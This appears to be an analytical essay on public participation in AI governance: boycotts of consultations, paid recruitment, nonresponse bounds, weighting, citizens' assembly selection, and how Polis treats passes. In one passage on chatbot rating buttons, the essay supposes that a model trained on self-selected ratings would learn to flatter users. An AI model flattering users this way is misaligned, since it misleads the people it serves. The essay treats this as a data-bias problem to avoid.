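Taking part can strengthen the sponsor, as some residents of the Paris banlieues objected. For a group that expects to lose, that is a drawback in addition to the time spent. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participatory AI governance has become highly effective at recording what communities say without letting it constrain institutions. Its examples include an Oakland ordinance that gave residents a strong legal say over police surveillance technology but passed with an exception for "exigent circumstances". The people who had campaigned for the ordinance immediately identified the exception as a way for institutions to evade it.

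A simple model adds this cost to the earlier calculation. Let $V$ be the value of what the group wants, $q$ the chance of getting it by taking part, and $r$ the chance of getting it by refusing. $C$ is again the cost of taking part, and $L$ is the harm to the group if it loses and its presence has made the result look legitimate. $K$ is the cost of refusing, including any ground the group loses on other questions because its votes are missing. The group should refuse if

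$$rV - K > qV - C - (1-q)L$$

Suppose an association of illustrators wants a rule against chatbots imitating living artists on request. Let $V = 100$, $C = 5$ and $K = 8$. The table gives the value of each choice in four situations.

| Situation | $q$ | $r$ | $L$ | Take part | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group expects to lose and the sponsor can ignore it | 5% | 0% | 20 | −19 | −8 |
| The same, but the sponsor publishes the group's dissent beside the result | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0 | −8 |
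| The group expects to lose, but the sponsor needs it and the refusal is public | 5% | 20% | 20 | −19 | 12 |
| The group has a fair chance of winning | 40% | 20% | 20 | 23 | 12 |

In the first situation, the illustrators gain nothing by refusing, but they refuse because taking part would be worse. If the sponsor prints their objections prominently, taking part no longer implies consent, and they do better to join. In the third, they can use refusal to bargain. If the threat of refusing persuaded the sponsor to change the agenda and raised $q$ to 40%, they could take part and expect 23 instead of 12.

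National elections offer the most evidence on whether boycotts and boycott threats work. In *Threaten but Participate*, Frankel (2010) studied 171 threatened and actual boycotts between 1990 and 2009 and concluded that actual boycotts almost always fail, while threats can win concessions. Before South Africa's 1994 election, Nelson Mandela was under pressure at home and abroad to make the vote fully representative. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the mainly Zulu Inkatha party, threatened to stay out. He took part after winning a change to the ballot and more autonomy for his region. Inkatha then defeated Mandela's party in that region, though it won only a small share of the national vote. In Cambodia in 1998, four parties threatened a boycott, and the government, which wanted foreign lenders to resume loans, let an ousted prince return to politics.

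Sunni parties in Iraq also sought concessions before the January 2005 election but got none. They boycotted it, won five of 275 seats, and lost their fair share of influence over the new constitution. When they took part that December, they won 55 seats. A boycott's visibility alone may not help much either. Opposition parties boycotted Mali's 1997 election and reported turnout was under 10%, but the United States still recognised the result.

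Frankel's comparison probably makes boycott threats look better than they are. A party tends to carry out a boycott when its threat has already failed, often because the government didn't need the party, so actual boycotts include many of the weakest cases. He also judges boycotts largely by seats and power, which matter less to a group trying to avoid endorsing a process. *Opting out?*, a Uppsala University research project running from 2025 to 2027, starts from the view that there is too little research on why some election boycotts succeed more than others.

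Quotas further weaken an individual's silent refusal of an AI survey. If a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio drops out because she objects to the company, the survey firm can replace her with another woman of the same age and region. The published sample still looks balanced, so her refusal only removes her objection from the results. An association of nurses has more leverage if the developer is selling a medical chatbot and needs to say that nurses helped write its rules. The association still has to announce its refusal and its conditions, preferably while the developer can change the process. If a vote requires a minimum turnout, staying away can also help invalidate the result.

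Groups often have to decide whether to take part without knowing how much the sponsor needs them. *Participation and boycott in authoritarian elections* (2017) builds its model around a similar problem, the opposition's uncertainty about how strong the regime is. An illustrators' association might overestimate its importance, refuse to take part, and lose its say for nothing. Outside observers can make taking part less risky. Kelley (2011) quotes a 1989 memorandum in which the National Democratic Institute, an American body that monitors elections, says that the presence of observers encourages parties to participate. An independent auditor with access to a developer's data and decisions might have a similar effect.

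### Whom payment brings in

Payment offsets $C$, so it should help people who would take part if they could spare the time. Austria's Good Council for Redistribution tried it on an unusual scale. In 2024, Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, asked 50 residents to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her inheritance. Members received €1,200 for each of six weekends. The organisers also provided interpreters and paid for childcare.

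*Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 14.2% of 10,000 randomly chosen people registered, compared with the usual rate of about 5% for such forums. Austria's government-run climate council had paid €100 a weekend and drawn less than half as much interest. But the extra registrations can't all be credited to the Good Council's allowance, because nobody randomised the pay and the council also had worldwide press coverage and €25 million to give away.

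The people who registered were still far from representative of the country. University graduates registered at 2.3 times their share of the population, people with only compulsory schooling at 0.38 times, and the poorest quarter at 0.6 times. Unemployed people were slightly over-represented. The large pool also let the organisers correct the imbalance by quota. They needed 12 members with only compulsory schooling and had 126 to choose from.

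Haselmayer also asked 302 of those who had registered why they wanted to take part. Only 8% of the unemployed said that fair pay didn't matter at all, compared with 22% of people in work and 34% of pensioners. Pay also mattered more to people with little interest in politics. Consultations often miss the unemployed and people with little interest in politics, so the result is encouraging. But it comes only from people who had registered, so it can't show what would have persuaded the 86% who didn't.

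Payment seems to have been less effective at attracting people who disagreed with the project's premise. Among those who registered, the share who thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed was 0.55 times their share of the population. They may have found the topic dull or suspected that a campaigner for wealth taxes had already settled on the answer. The organisers reserved 12 of the 50 seats for people with this view. An AI developer could similarly set a quota for people who distrust AI companies, although it would reach only those willing to register.

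Ubuntu-AI, one of the teams that OpenAI funded, built a platform through which African creatives could be paid for contributing to machine learning about their own designs and backgrounds. This is closer to a licence fee than to an allowance for answering a survey, and it may suit people who object to giving a company their work for free. The platform's existence doesn't show whether payment changed who took part. Payment also can't remove every practical barrier. OpenAI reports that a team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

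For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers who had recruited participants. One interviewee said that projects should pay community organisations and their staff as well as participants, because coordination is work too. They recommended stressing compensation when approaching strangers, but warned that an unexpected offer of money can sound like "weird marketing research". They also said that a refusal might reflect a deeper mistrust of researchers and their institutions. Kim and colleagues did not interview the community groups, so they could not check these impressions.

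There is little experimental evidence on paying people to accept an invitation. Haselmayer cites one study, by Neblo (2010), which found that financial incentives may make people more willing to join a forum, but the invitation was hypothetical. A developer that randomly assigns invitees to different versions of a consultation could also vary the payment, from $5 to $60, and see whether more money brings in only night-shift workers or also people who distrust the company.

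## How far can self-selection move the result?

A developer that can't find out why some people didn't take part can still work out how much they could change the result. It needs only the participants' answer and the share of people who didn't take part.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Suppose a developer asks whether its chatbot should remember past conversations unless the user turns memory off. Let $a$ be the absent share of the population, $p$ the support for this rule among participants, and $q$ the support among absent people. Support in the whole population, $S$, is the average of the two groups, each counted in proportion to its size:

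$$S = (1-a)\,p + a\,q$$

If the developer reports the participants' answer as everyone's, its error is

$$p - S = a\,(p - q)$$

A low response rate therefore does little harm if absent people think like participants, and a high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. If 60% of people are absent and their support is 5 points lower than the participants', the error is 3 points. If only 10% are boycotting the survey but their support is 50 points lower, the error is 5 points.

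The developer can measure $p$ and sometimes $a$. It can't measure $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Putting in those two extremes gives the lowest and highest support that the answers allow:

$$(1-a)\,p \;\le\; S \;\le\; (1-a)\,p + a$$

If 70% of participants support the rule and 15% of the population is absent, true support is between 59.5% (85% of 70%) and 74.5%. The table keeps participants' support at 70% and varies the absent share.

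| Absent share | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support | Support among absent people that a majority requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 59.5% | 74.5% | None |
| 30% | 49% | 79% | More than 3.3% |
| 50% | 35% | 85% | More than 30% |
| 97% | 2.1% | 99.1% | More than 49.4% |

A majority is certain to hold, whatever the absent people think, only if $(1-a)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$. With 15% absent, more than 58.8% of participants must support the rule, and with 30% absent, more than 71.4%. Once half the population is absent, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a majority. The last column gives a more realistic test. When 30% are absent, the majority fails only if no more than about one absent person in 30 supports the rule. Support that low is hard to believe of any group except an organised boycott. When 97% are absent, their opinion almost entirely determines the answer.

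Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the distance between the bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer. Inviting more people doesn't narrow the bounds, because a bigger sample also has more missing answers.

If the developer invites people at random, $a$ is the share of invited people who don't reply. People who weren't invited don't widen the bounds, because the random draw makes the invited people typical of everyone else. But with a commercial survey panel or an open call for comments, people who never joined the panel or never heard about the call also count toward $a$, which is probably close to 100%.

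Election polls have much the same problem. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) answered. Of those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Assuming nothing about the voters who didn't answer, Dominitz and Manski put Trump's support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

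Many researchers see no use in a range that wide. William Cochran, a statistician who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, had decided by 1977 that the errors it gave were too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers can narrow the range with assumptions, but that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, so they should start with none and show the effect of each one they add. For example, supporters of a candidate who is behind may be less willing to talk to pollsters. Dominitz and Manski assumed that Trump's support was up to 10 points lower among people who didn't answer than among those who did. Their estimate of his support fell to 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points, so a fairly mild assumption was enough to erase his lead.

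A developer could do the same. If 70% of participants are in favour, and support among the 97% of people who did not take part is within 10 points of that, support in the whole population lies between 60.3% and 79.7%. It falls to 50% or below only if support among non-participants is at least 20.6 points lower than among participants.

Response rates give another way to judge whether that is plausible. Let $k$ be the supporters' rate of taking part divided by the opponents' rate. Then

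$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k \times \frac{S}{1-S}$$

An evenly divided public produces 70% support if $k$ is about 2.3. With an overall response rate of 3%, that means 4.2% of supporters and 1.8% of opponents took part. Gaps of that size occur in practice. In Austria's Good Council, university graduates registered about six times as readily as people with only compulsory schooling.

### Three ways for answers to go missing

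Whether absent people think like participants depends on why they are absent. Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data:

- Data are missing completely at random when absence has nothing to do with the person, as when a software fault deletes every twentieth invitation.
- Data are missing at random when absence depends only on traits the developer knows. Retired people may reply less often than students, but the retired people who reply have the same views as those who don't.
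- Data are missing not at random when absence depends on the opinion itself, as with the phone-ban opponents who threw away the school's form more often than supporters of the same age and income.

The names are confusing, since data "missing at random" can be missing in a very uneven pattern. Manski also uses the term more strictly, for absence unrelated to people's answers, and thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) likewise calls "missing completely at random" an implausible model of nonresponse in voluntary surveys. The replies alone can't show whether data are missing at random, because that would require knowing the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

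Knowing why some people are absent can still help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) looks at a study of HIV in Malawi in which some people's status was not recorded because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. The paper narrows the bounds by treating these gaps as unrelated to whether the person had HIV. Suppose 30% of people are absent from the memory survey, but a random fault accounts for half of them. The other 85% still represent the public, and 15 of those 85, or 17.6%, chose not to reply. If 70% of participants support the rule, true support lies between 57.6% and 75.3%, instead of between 49% and 79%, so a majority of the public must support it.

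Not all capacity absence is random, though. People who work nights may want different things from a chatbot than people with free evenings. If the night workers who don't reply have the same views as those who do, and the developer knows who works nights, the data are missing at random and weighting can correct for the gap. Data lost to protest are usually missing not at random, because people who reject the company probably also disagree with participants about how much its chatbot should remember.

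### What weighting repairs

Weighting means counting some replies as more than one person and others as less. Suppose half the public is under 50, and 80% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support the memory rule, so true support is 60%. If the developer gets 800 replies from younger people and 200 from older people, 72% of the replies will be in favour. If it then counts each younger reply as 0.625 of a person and each older reply as 2.5 people, each half counts as 500 people and the result returns to 60%.

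Weighting by age works here because, within each age group, the people who replied had the same views as those who didn't. Now suppose that half of each age group trusts AI companies, and that these people are three times as likely to reply as the rest of their age group. Among younger people, everyone who trusts the companies supports the rule, compared with 60% of the rest. Among older people, the figures are 60% and 20%. True support is still 60%, but 82% of the replies are in favour, and weighting by age only brings that down to 70%.

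Weighting can even increase the error, a risk that Dominitz and Manski also mention. Suppose 60% of younger people support the rule, and the younger people who reply are typical of their age group. Only 40% of older people support it, but the 200 who answer an online survey about chatbots are mostly computer enthusiasts, and 90% of them are in favour. Weighting then counts each of these unrepresentative respondents two and a half times.

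| Who replies | True support | Raw result | Weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people reply more often | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| People who trust AI companies also reply more often | 60% | 82% | 70% |
| The older people who reply are unusually keen | 50% | 66% | 75% |

Adding gender and region to the weights doesn't change this, unless those traits correlate with trust in AI companies. Recruitment quotas have the same limit.

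The developer could try to correct for self-selection by asking participants how much they trust AI companies and weighting their answers to match the level of trust in the country. This would require a reliable national figure, which would probably come from another survey, and people who distrust companies and researchers may have avoided that one too.

### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

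A spoonful of soup is enough to judge the whole pot, however large, if the cook has stirred it well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses this comparison to explain why small random samples work, and then calculates what happens without the stirring. The error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

$$p - S = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

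Here $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ measures how much opinions vary (at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question), and $\rho$ is the correlation between holding an opinion and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to take part.

Meng estimated that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. Even a value this small produces an error of roughly 2.5 points in a sample of 1% of the electorate, about 2.3 million people, if the country is evenly divided. That is the typical error of a random sample of 400. It occurs if 0.95% of one side and 1.05% of the other take part, a difference of one voter in a thousand. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so the pollster would be very confident of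 a wrong result, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

The American vaccination campaign of 2021 let researchers check large surveys against official records. The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that in late May, a survey of Facebook users put the share of adults with a first dose of a Covid vaccine at 70%, when the true figure was 53%. The survey collected about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compares it with a Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people, which was 14 points too high, and an Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000, which was 4.2 points too high. In April, a week of Facebook responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of ten people would. If people answered truthfully, the gap between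 53% and 70% implies that $k$ was about 2, even after weighting.

The surveys' weights explain only part of the difference. The Facebook survey didn't adjust for education, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau adjusted for both education and race and still missed by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also played a part. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets to members without internet access. When the researchers reweighted one of its polls using only age and gender, the estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at about the same time. Careful recruitment probably improved accuracy more than the weights did.

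*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this work, objects that $\rho$ is hard to interpret if people misreport what they did, and that it doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their figure combines every source of error, including badly worded questions. In their data, both large surveys also got the trend wrong, overestimating how fast vaccination was rising.

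Surveys in other countries also got vaccination rates wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 surveys that clearly missed, 24 overestimated vaccination. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a self-selected survey with a median of 25,000 participants was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey with 2,700 was off by 14. Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the United States, and two of them missed the official figure.

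The error may be a different size for opinions about AI rules than for vaccination, which is something people have done. Evidence on political preference is more directly comparable. The Cooperative Election Study builds its sample of 60,000 by drawing adults from census data and finding the most similar volunteer for each. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found that this matched sample still had too few Trump voters in the 2024 election, with $\rho$ at −0.0030, compared with Meng's −0.0045 for 2016. Counting all respondents, the 4,035 Californians estimated Trump's vote no more accurately than 13 randomly chosen people would.

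Chooi then corrected the 2024 estimates using the bias measured in 2016, and the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. An AI developer can't make the same correction, because no election measures what the whole public thinks about chatbot memory. The developer could add a question for which the public's true figure is known, such as how many people have had a particular vaccine. A wrong result would show that the sample isn't representative, but a sample that matches the public on vaccination could still differ from it on AI.

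### Choosing a panel from volunteers

Citizens' assemblies deal with self-selection by choosing members in two stages. Organisers first send thousands of invitations to randomly chosen people or addresses, and those who are willing join a pool of volunteers. Typically only 2 to 5% are willing, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). The organisers then draw the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas. A panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women and a set number of people without a degree.

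Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal, because someone from a group with few volunteers is more likely to get a seat. Older selection methods added people one at a time while trying not to break a quota, which left some volunteers with almost no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas, then sets the odds of drawing each one. It makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In tests on data from ten real assemblies, the least likely volunteer had between 26% and 65% of the chance a plain lottery would have given, whereas an older method left some volunteers with a chance close to zero in nine of the ten.

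This makes selection fairer only among people who volunteered. The method in the 2020 paper is meant to be fair to the whole population. It estimates each volunteer's probability of joining the pool, $q_i$, and selects people roughly in proportion to $1/q_i$. A volunteer from a group in which 2% accept is about five times as likely to be selected as one from a group in which 10% accept, which cancels out the difference in willingness.

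The method requires everyone to have some chance of joining. Someone who would never accept has a $q_i$ of zero, and no weight can put that person on the panel. Even a very low chance is a problem, because the guarantee requires the number of invitations multiplied by the lowest $q_i$ to be much larger than the panel. If the most reluctant people accept one time in a thousand and 40,000 letters go out, that product is 40, which only equals the size of a 40-person panel. The estimates of $q_i$ are also based on traits such as age and education. If people who distrust AI companies accept 1% of the time and others of the same age and education accept 5% of the time, the algorithm will treat them alike.

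Organisers can set a quota for an attitude, as the Good Council did, but Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024) report in *Fair Enough?* that they rarely do. They also find that participants tend to be more politically engaged than average and to hold firmer views on the topic. Climate Assembly UK, another exception, used views on climate as one of seven criteria when it picked 110 members from 1,727 volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. Such a quota guards against filling the assembly with campaigners, but the unconcerned members had still volunteered, and they may have been more open to persuasion than unconcerned people who ignored the invitation. With so few seats, a small group's only representatives can also be one or two atypical members.

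### Who answers questions about AI

There is less evidence on AI consultations. In the best-known finding, some of OpenAI's ten grant teams noticed that their online recruits were optimistic about AI. OpenAI gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows the likely effect. Suppose half the public is optimistic, and that 80% of optimists and 40% of everyone else approve of a chatbot's behaviour. Approval among the public is then 60%, but it would be 68% in a sample where 70% are optimists and 76% in one where 90% are. Most of the teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology, whose views on AI may differ from those of the people recruited.

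Collective Dialogues produced policy guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. This is good evidence that the guidelines didn't favour one party's voters among the participants, but it reveals little about a divide between people who like AI and people who avoid it, which could exist within all three groups. Support of 72% guarantees a majority of the public only if fewer than about 31% of people are absent. An evenly split public would produce the same figure if supporters were 2.6 times as likely as opponents to take part.

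Taking part can also create a difference between participants and everyone else. Two of the teams found that a session on AI policy made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, so even a randomly chosen group would leave with more confidence in the process than people who didn't attend. A developer that wants to know what the public thinks of public consultation should ask participants before the session starts.

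Many teams also reported that opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People may have changed their minds. But if more enthusiasts reply on Monday and more sceptics on Tuesday, support will fall even though nobody's opinion has changed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the teams asked the same people again, which would have shown whether their opinions had changed.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment used screening questions about generative AI, which allow a rough estimate of how far self-selection could move the result. Suppose, generously, that the 58% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT could all have passed the screen and that all of them took part. If 90% of them agreed with a principle, support among all adults would be between 52% and 94%, depending on the views of the other 42%. If fewer than 86% agreed, a majority of the public could have been opposed. It is very unlikely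 that everyone who had never heard of ChatGPT would have rejected the same principle, but far more people were absent than this calculation assumes.

Reporting gaps like Anthropic's are common in the field. Kim and colleagues found that the 37 AI projects they reviewed often left out important details about recruitment. They also cite interviews by Kallina and Singh (2024) in which 70% of AI practitioners said their samples weren't inclusive enough. Without knowing how many people were invited, an outsider can't calculate even the widest bounds.

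Self-selection also affects everyday feedback from users. Many chatbots have rating buttons under each answer, and most users can ignore them. Suppose 10 million people see a more flattering style of answer and are evenly divided about it. If 3% of those who like it click thumbs-up and 1% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down, the developer will collect 200,000 ratings, 75% of them positive. A model trained to earn such ratings would learn to flatter everyone, including the 5 million people who dislike it. The developer would probably learn more by choosing 1,000 users at random and following up until most of them had answered.

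## What does a "pass" or a missing vote mean, and can it be filled in?

Even if everybody took part, a developer's data would still have gaps, because participants may not answer every question. The average participant in Anthropic's 2023 experiment voted on about 14% of the statements, and some of those votes were passes. Before it can count the votes, a developer has to decide what a pass means and how to treat statements a person never saw.

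### How much a pass counts

Huang and colleagues, who read passes as neutrality or indecision, measured how divided people were over each statement with a polarization index:

$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{agree}}{n_{total}} - \frac{n_{disagree}}{n_{total}}\right|$$

The polarization index runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The researchers thought passes dilute polarization, so they also calculated an adjusted index that multiplies this score by the share of votes that weren't passes.

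Suppose 100 people vote on a statement about how a chatbot should cite court rulings. Ten agree, nobody disagrees and 90 pass. If the total includes passes, the index is 0.9, the same as for a 55–45 split, so indifference looks like conflict. The adjusted index is then 0.09, the same as if 95.5% had agreed and 4.5% had disagreed, so indifference looks like near-consensus. If the total leaves passes out, both versions give 0, which means perfect agreement, based on only ten people.

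In the experiment, the median statement scored 0.25 on the index and 0.23 on the adjusted index. Passes therefore probably made up about 8% of the votes on a typical statement, too few to change the overall finding that participants mostly agreed.

Passes could make more difference to which statements entered the constitution. To get in, a statement needed a group-aware consensus, the product of the opinion groups' agreement rates, of at least 0.723. Here is an example with 100 voters in each of two groups:

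| | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Agreement, counting passes | Agreement, ignoring passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 94.1% |
| Group B | 75 | 5 | 20 | 75% | 93.8% |
| Score | | | | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The statement misses the cut-off if passes count, but easily exceeds it if they don't. If each pass counted as half a vote, the score would be 0.721, just below the cut-off.

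Polis counts passes as votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a group's agreement with a statement as the number of agrees divided by the total number of votes. Polis adds 1 to the agrees and 2 to the total, so that a group with no votes on a statement starts at one half. Huang and colleagues took the measure from *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), which treats a pass as one of three kinds of vote. A pass therefore lowers a statement's score exactly as much as a disagreement does.

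If both groups agree at the same rate, a statement needs just over 85% agreement to clear the cut-off. It therefore fails if 15% of each group pass, even if nobody objects, but gets in if 14% of each group reject it and everyone else agrees.

If Polis ignored passes, the statement about court rulings would look almost unanimous, which is a good reason to count them. But counting them makes it harder for rules that matter to only a few people to be adopted. The public's constitution did include a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, so participants will support rules that don't affect them. Most sighted people might still pass on a more technical rule, such as how a chatbot should label tables for a screen reader, and that would keep it out of the constitution.

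Polis treats passes differently when it sorts people into opinion groups. According to Small and colleagues, it records an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. If a person hasn't seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. Suppose 80% of voters agree with a statement and 20% disagree, so the average is 0.6. Someone who never saw the statement gets 0.6, which doesn't move them toward either side. Someone who passed gets 0, which is below average, so Polis moves them slightly toward the people who disagreed. If most voters disagree with a statement, a pass moves a person slightly toward those who agreed.

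Polis also drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of its map of opinions. They took part, but they belong to no group, so they can't affect the consensus score.

Passes also affect which statements other people see. Polis chooses each person's next statement partly at random, giving less weight to statements that many people have passed on. Other things being equal, a statement that half of voters passed on gets about 31% of the weight of one that a tenth passed on. A few early passes can therefore keep a statement from reaching people who would have had an opinion on it.

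### What people mean by it

In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion among people who build and use Polis, a maintainer wrote that the button serves many purposes and should remain a catch-all. The maintainer argued that a more specific symbol might discourage some of those uses, and that a vague third option makes the meaning of "agree" and "disagree" clearer. A user from the Netherlands reported that people in a Dutch test run were unsure what the third option was for and didn't feel inclined to use it.

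A single "pass" button is convenient for voters, but analysts can't tell from it why someone passed. The person might have no preference, not understand the statement, agree with only half of it, object to the question, or have a clear opinion they would rather not reveal.

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) found evidence of this last reason. In 1992, the National Election Study asked Americans whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools. Interviewers first asked people whether they had an opinion, and 35.3% gave none. Among those who gave one, 49.4% were in favour.

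Berinsky suspected that some opponents kept quiet for fear of sounding racist. He estimated two equations together, one predicting whether a person would give an opinion and the other predicting what it would be. If people's willingness to answer had nothing to do with their opinion, the errors in the two equations would be uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.75, so people who were more willing to answer than their traits predicted also tended to be more supportive than predicted. After correcting for this, Berinsky put support at 35.9%. For that estimate to be right, only about one in nine of the people who gave no opinion could have been in favour.

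Berinsky tested the method on an election because no official record shows what Americans really thought about school integration. Shortly before New York's 1989 mayoral election, a poll gave David Dinkins, who was black, 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. The poll had found 14% undecided. If everyone else voted as they had said, about four in five of the undecided must have chosen Dinkins's white opponent, Rudolph Giuliani.

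This is good evidence that people can use "don't know" to hide opposition, though one election is a weak test and the poll may have been wrong for other reasons. People probably feel less pressure on Polis, where there is no interviewer. Still, Anthropic's organisers asked participants to vote on whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and some opponents may have passed rather than voted against it.

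Berinsky later called the problem "exclusion bias", according to a review of his book *Silent Voices* (2005), meaning that polls leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know. *Income inequality and opinion expression gap in the American public* (2022) reports that earlier research has shown poorer Americans are more likely to withhold their policy preferences in surveys. If a developer deletes the passes, the result may therefore tilt toward richer participants.

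Other researchers have found that most people who answer "don't know" really don't know. Lack of knowledge and a withheld opinion call for different corrections, because a person who knows nothing about a topic has no hidden vote to recover. A developer could find out which is more common by asking a random tenth of the people who pass to choose a reason from a short list.

### Taking the option away

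Many survey organisations avoid "don't know" answers by not offering the option. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions online. Everyone could skip questions, and a random half also had a "don't know" button. Those without the button skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it gave no opinion 2,868 times, or 15% of the time, and on the estate tax question, 38.5% of them said they didn't know. A form that only lets people skip questions will therefore miss nearly all of the indecision.

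Among people who took a side, the button shifted the balance of opinion by about one point on average, which could easily be chance. But it had a large effect on people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax when there was no button, but when there was one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. Elkjær and Wlezien think that many people without an opinion guess when they have no button, which pulls the result toward 50–50. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the button did not have the expected effect on this group.

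Offering a "pass" button can also change whether a rule has majority support. Averaged over the eight policies, 67.3% of all participants were in favour without the button and 58.8% with it. A developer that removes the button can more easily announce that most people support its rules.

Guessing also affects the comparisons that developers use for training. Suppose 60% of raters have a real preference between two answers and favour A by nine to one, while the other 40% guess at random. A then wins 74% of the comparisons, which the usual formula converts to a lead of 1.05 points over B. If only the raters with a preference had voted, the lead would be 2.2 points. The guesses cut the lead by about half, and the developer can't tell that they did.

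A forced choice can even make people appear to think the opposite of what they do. The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results came out in 2018, asked people which of two groups an out-of-control self-driving car should spare. The answers appeared to show a preference for saving some kinds of people over others. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added a third option, to treat the two groups equally, and most people chose it for traits such as gender and social status. They thought the car should ignore those traits, but the original format gave them no way to say so.

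Some model comparisons do offer more than two choices. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, has let them vote for a tie or for "both are bad". A visitor who votes for a tie might be happy with either answer, while one who votes "both are bad" is happy with neither. If the analyst counts each vote as half a win for both models, that difference is lost. The usual formula can't recover it, because it depends only on the gap between the two models' scores, so lowering both by five points wouldn't change its prediction. To learn that people found both answers unacceptable, a developer would have to analyse the "both are bad" votes separately.

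### Predicting votes that nobody cast

When people haven't seen a statement, a platform can estimate how they would have voted. This is matrix completion, which means predicting the blanks in a table from the entries that are already there. Polis's method, filling in the average, is the crudest version, since everyone who missed a statement gets the same value. A common alternative gives each person a separate prediction:

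1. Make a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enter the votes.
2. Give every person and every statement a short list of numbers, which are random at first.
3. To predict a vote, multiply the person's first number by the statement's first number, do the same with the second numbers, and so on. Add up the results and convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1.
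4. Compare the predictions with the real votes, and adjust all the numbers until they fit well.
5. Use the final numbers to fill in the blanks.

Suppose a participant named Elif ends up with the numbers 0.9 and −0.2, and a statement about medical warnings with 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying the first numbers together, then the second, and adding the results gives 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, which converts to a 65% chance that Elif would agree. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, but if cautious people tend to vote alike, one of them may come to measure caution.

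The method works only if opinions are correlated, so that a person's votes on some statements help predict their votes on others. The usual versions also assume that whether a vote is missing doesn't depend on how the person would have voted. This assumption is fairly reasonable on Polis, where the software chooses which statements each person sees, although people choose when to stop voting.

Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet (2020), in *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model*, replace the second assumption. In their model, the chance that a vote is on record can depend on the person, the item and the vote itself. For example, a member of parliament might have a 73% chance of voting on a bill she supports and a 27% chance on one she opposes, so an absence would suggest that she opposes the bill. They applied the model to the lower house of the French Parliament, and it gave a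 plausible explanation of why some members didn't vote. But members who miss one vote have usually taken part in others, whereas someone who ignored a developer's invitation has an entirely empty row, with no clue to that person's opinions.

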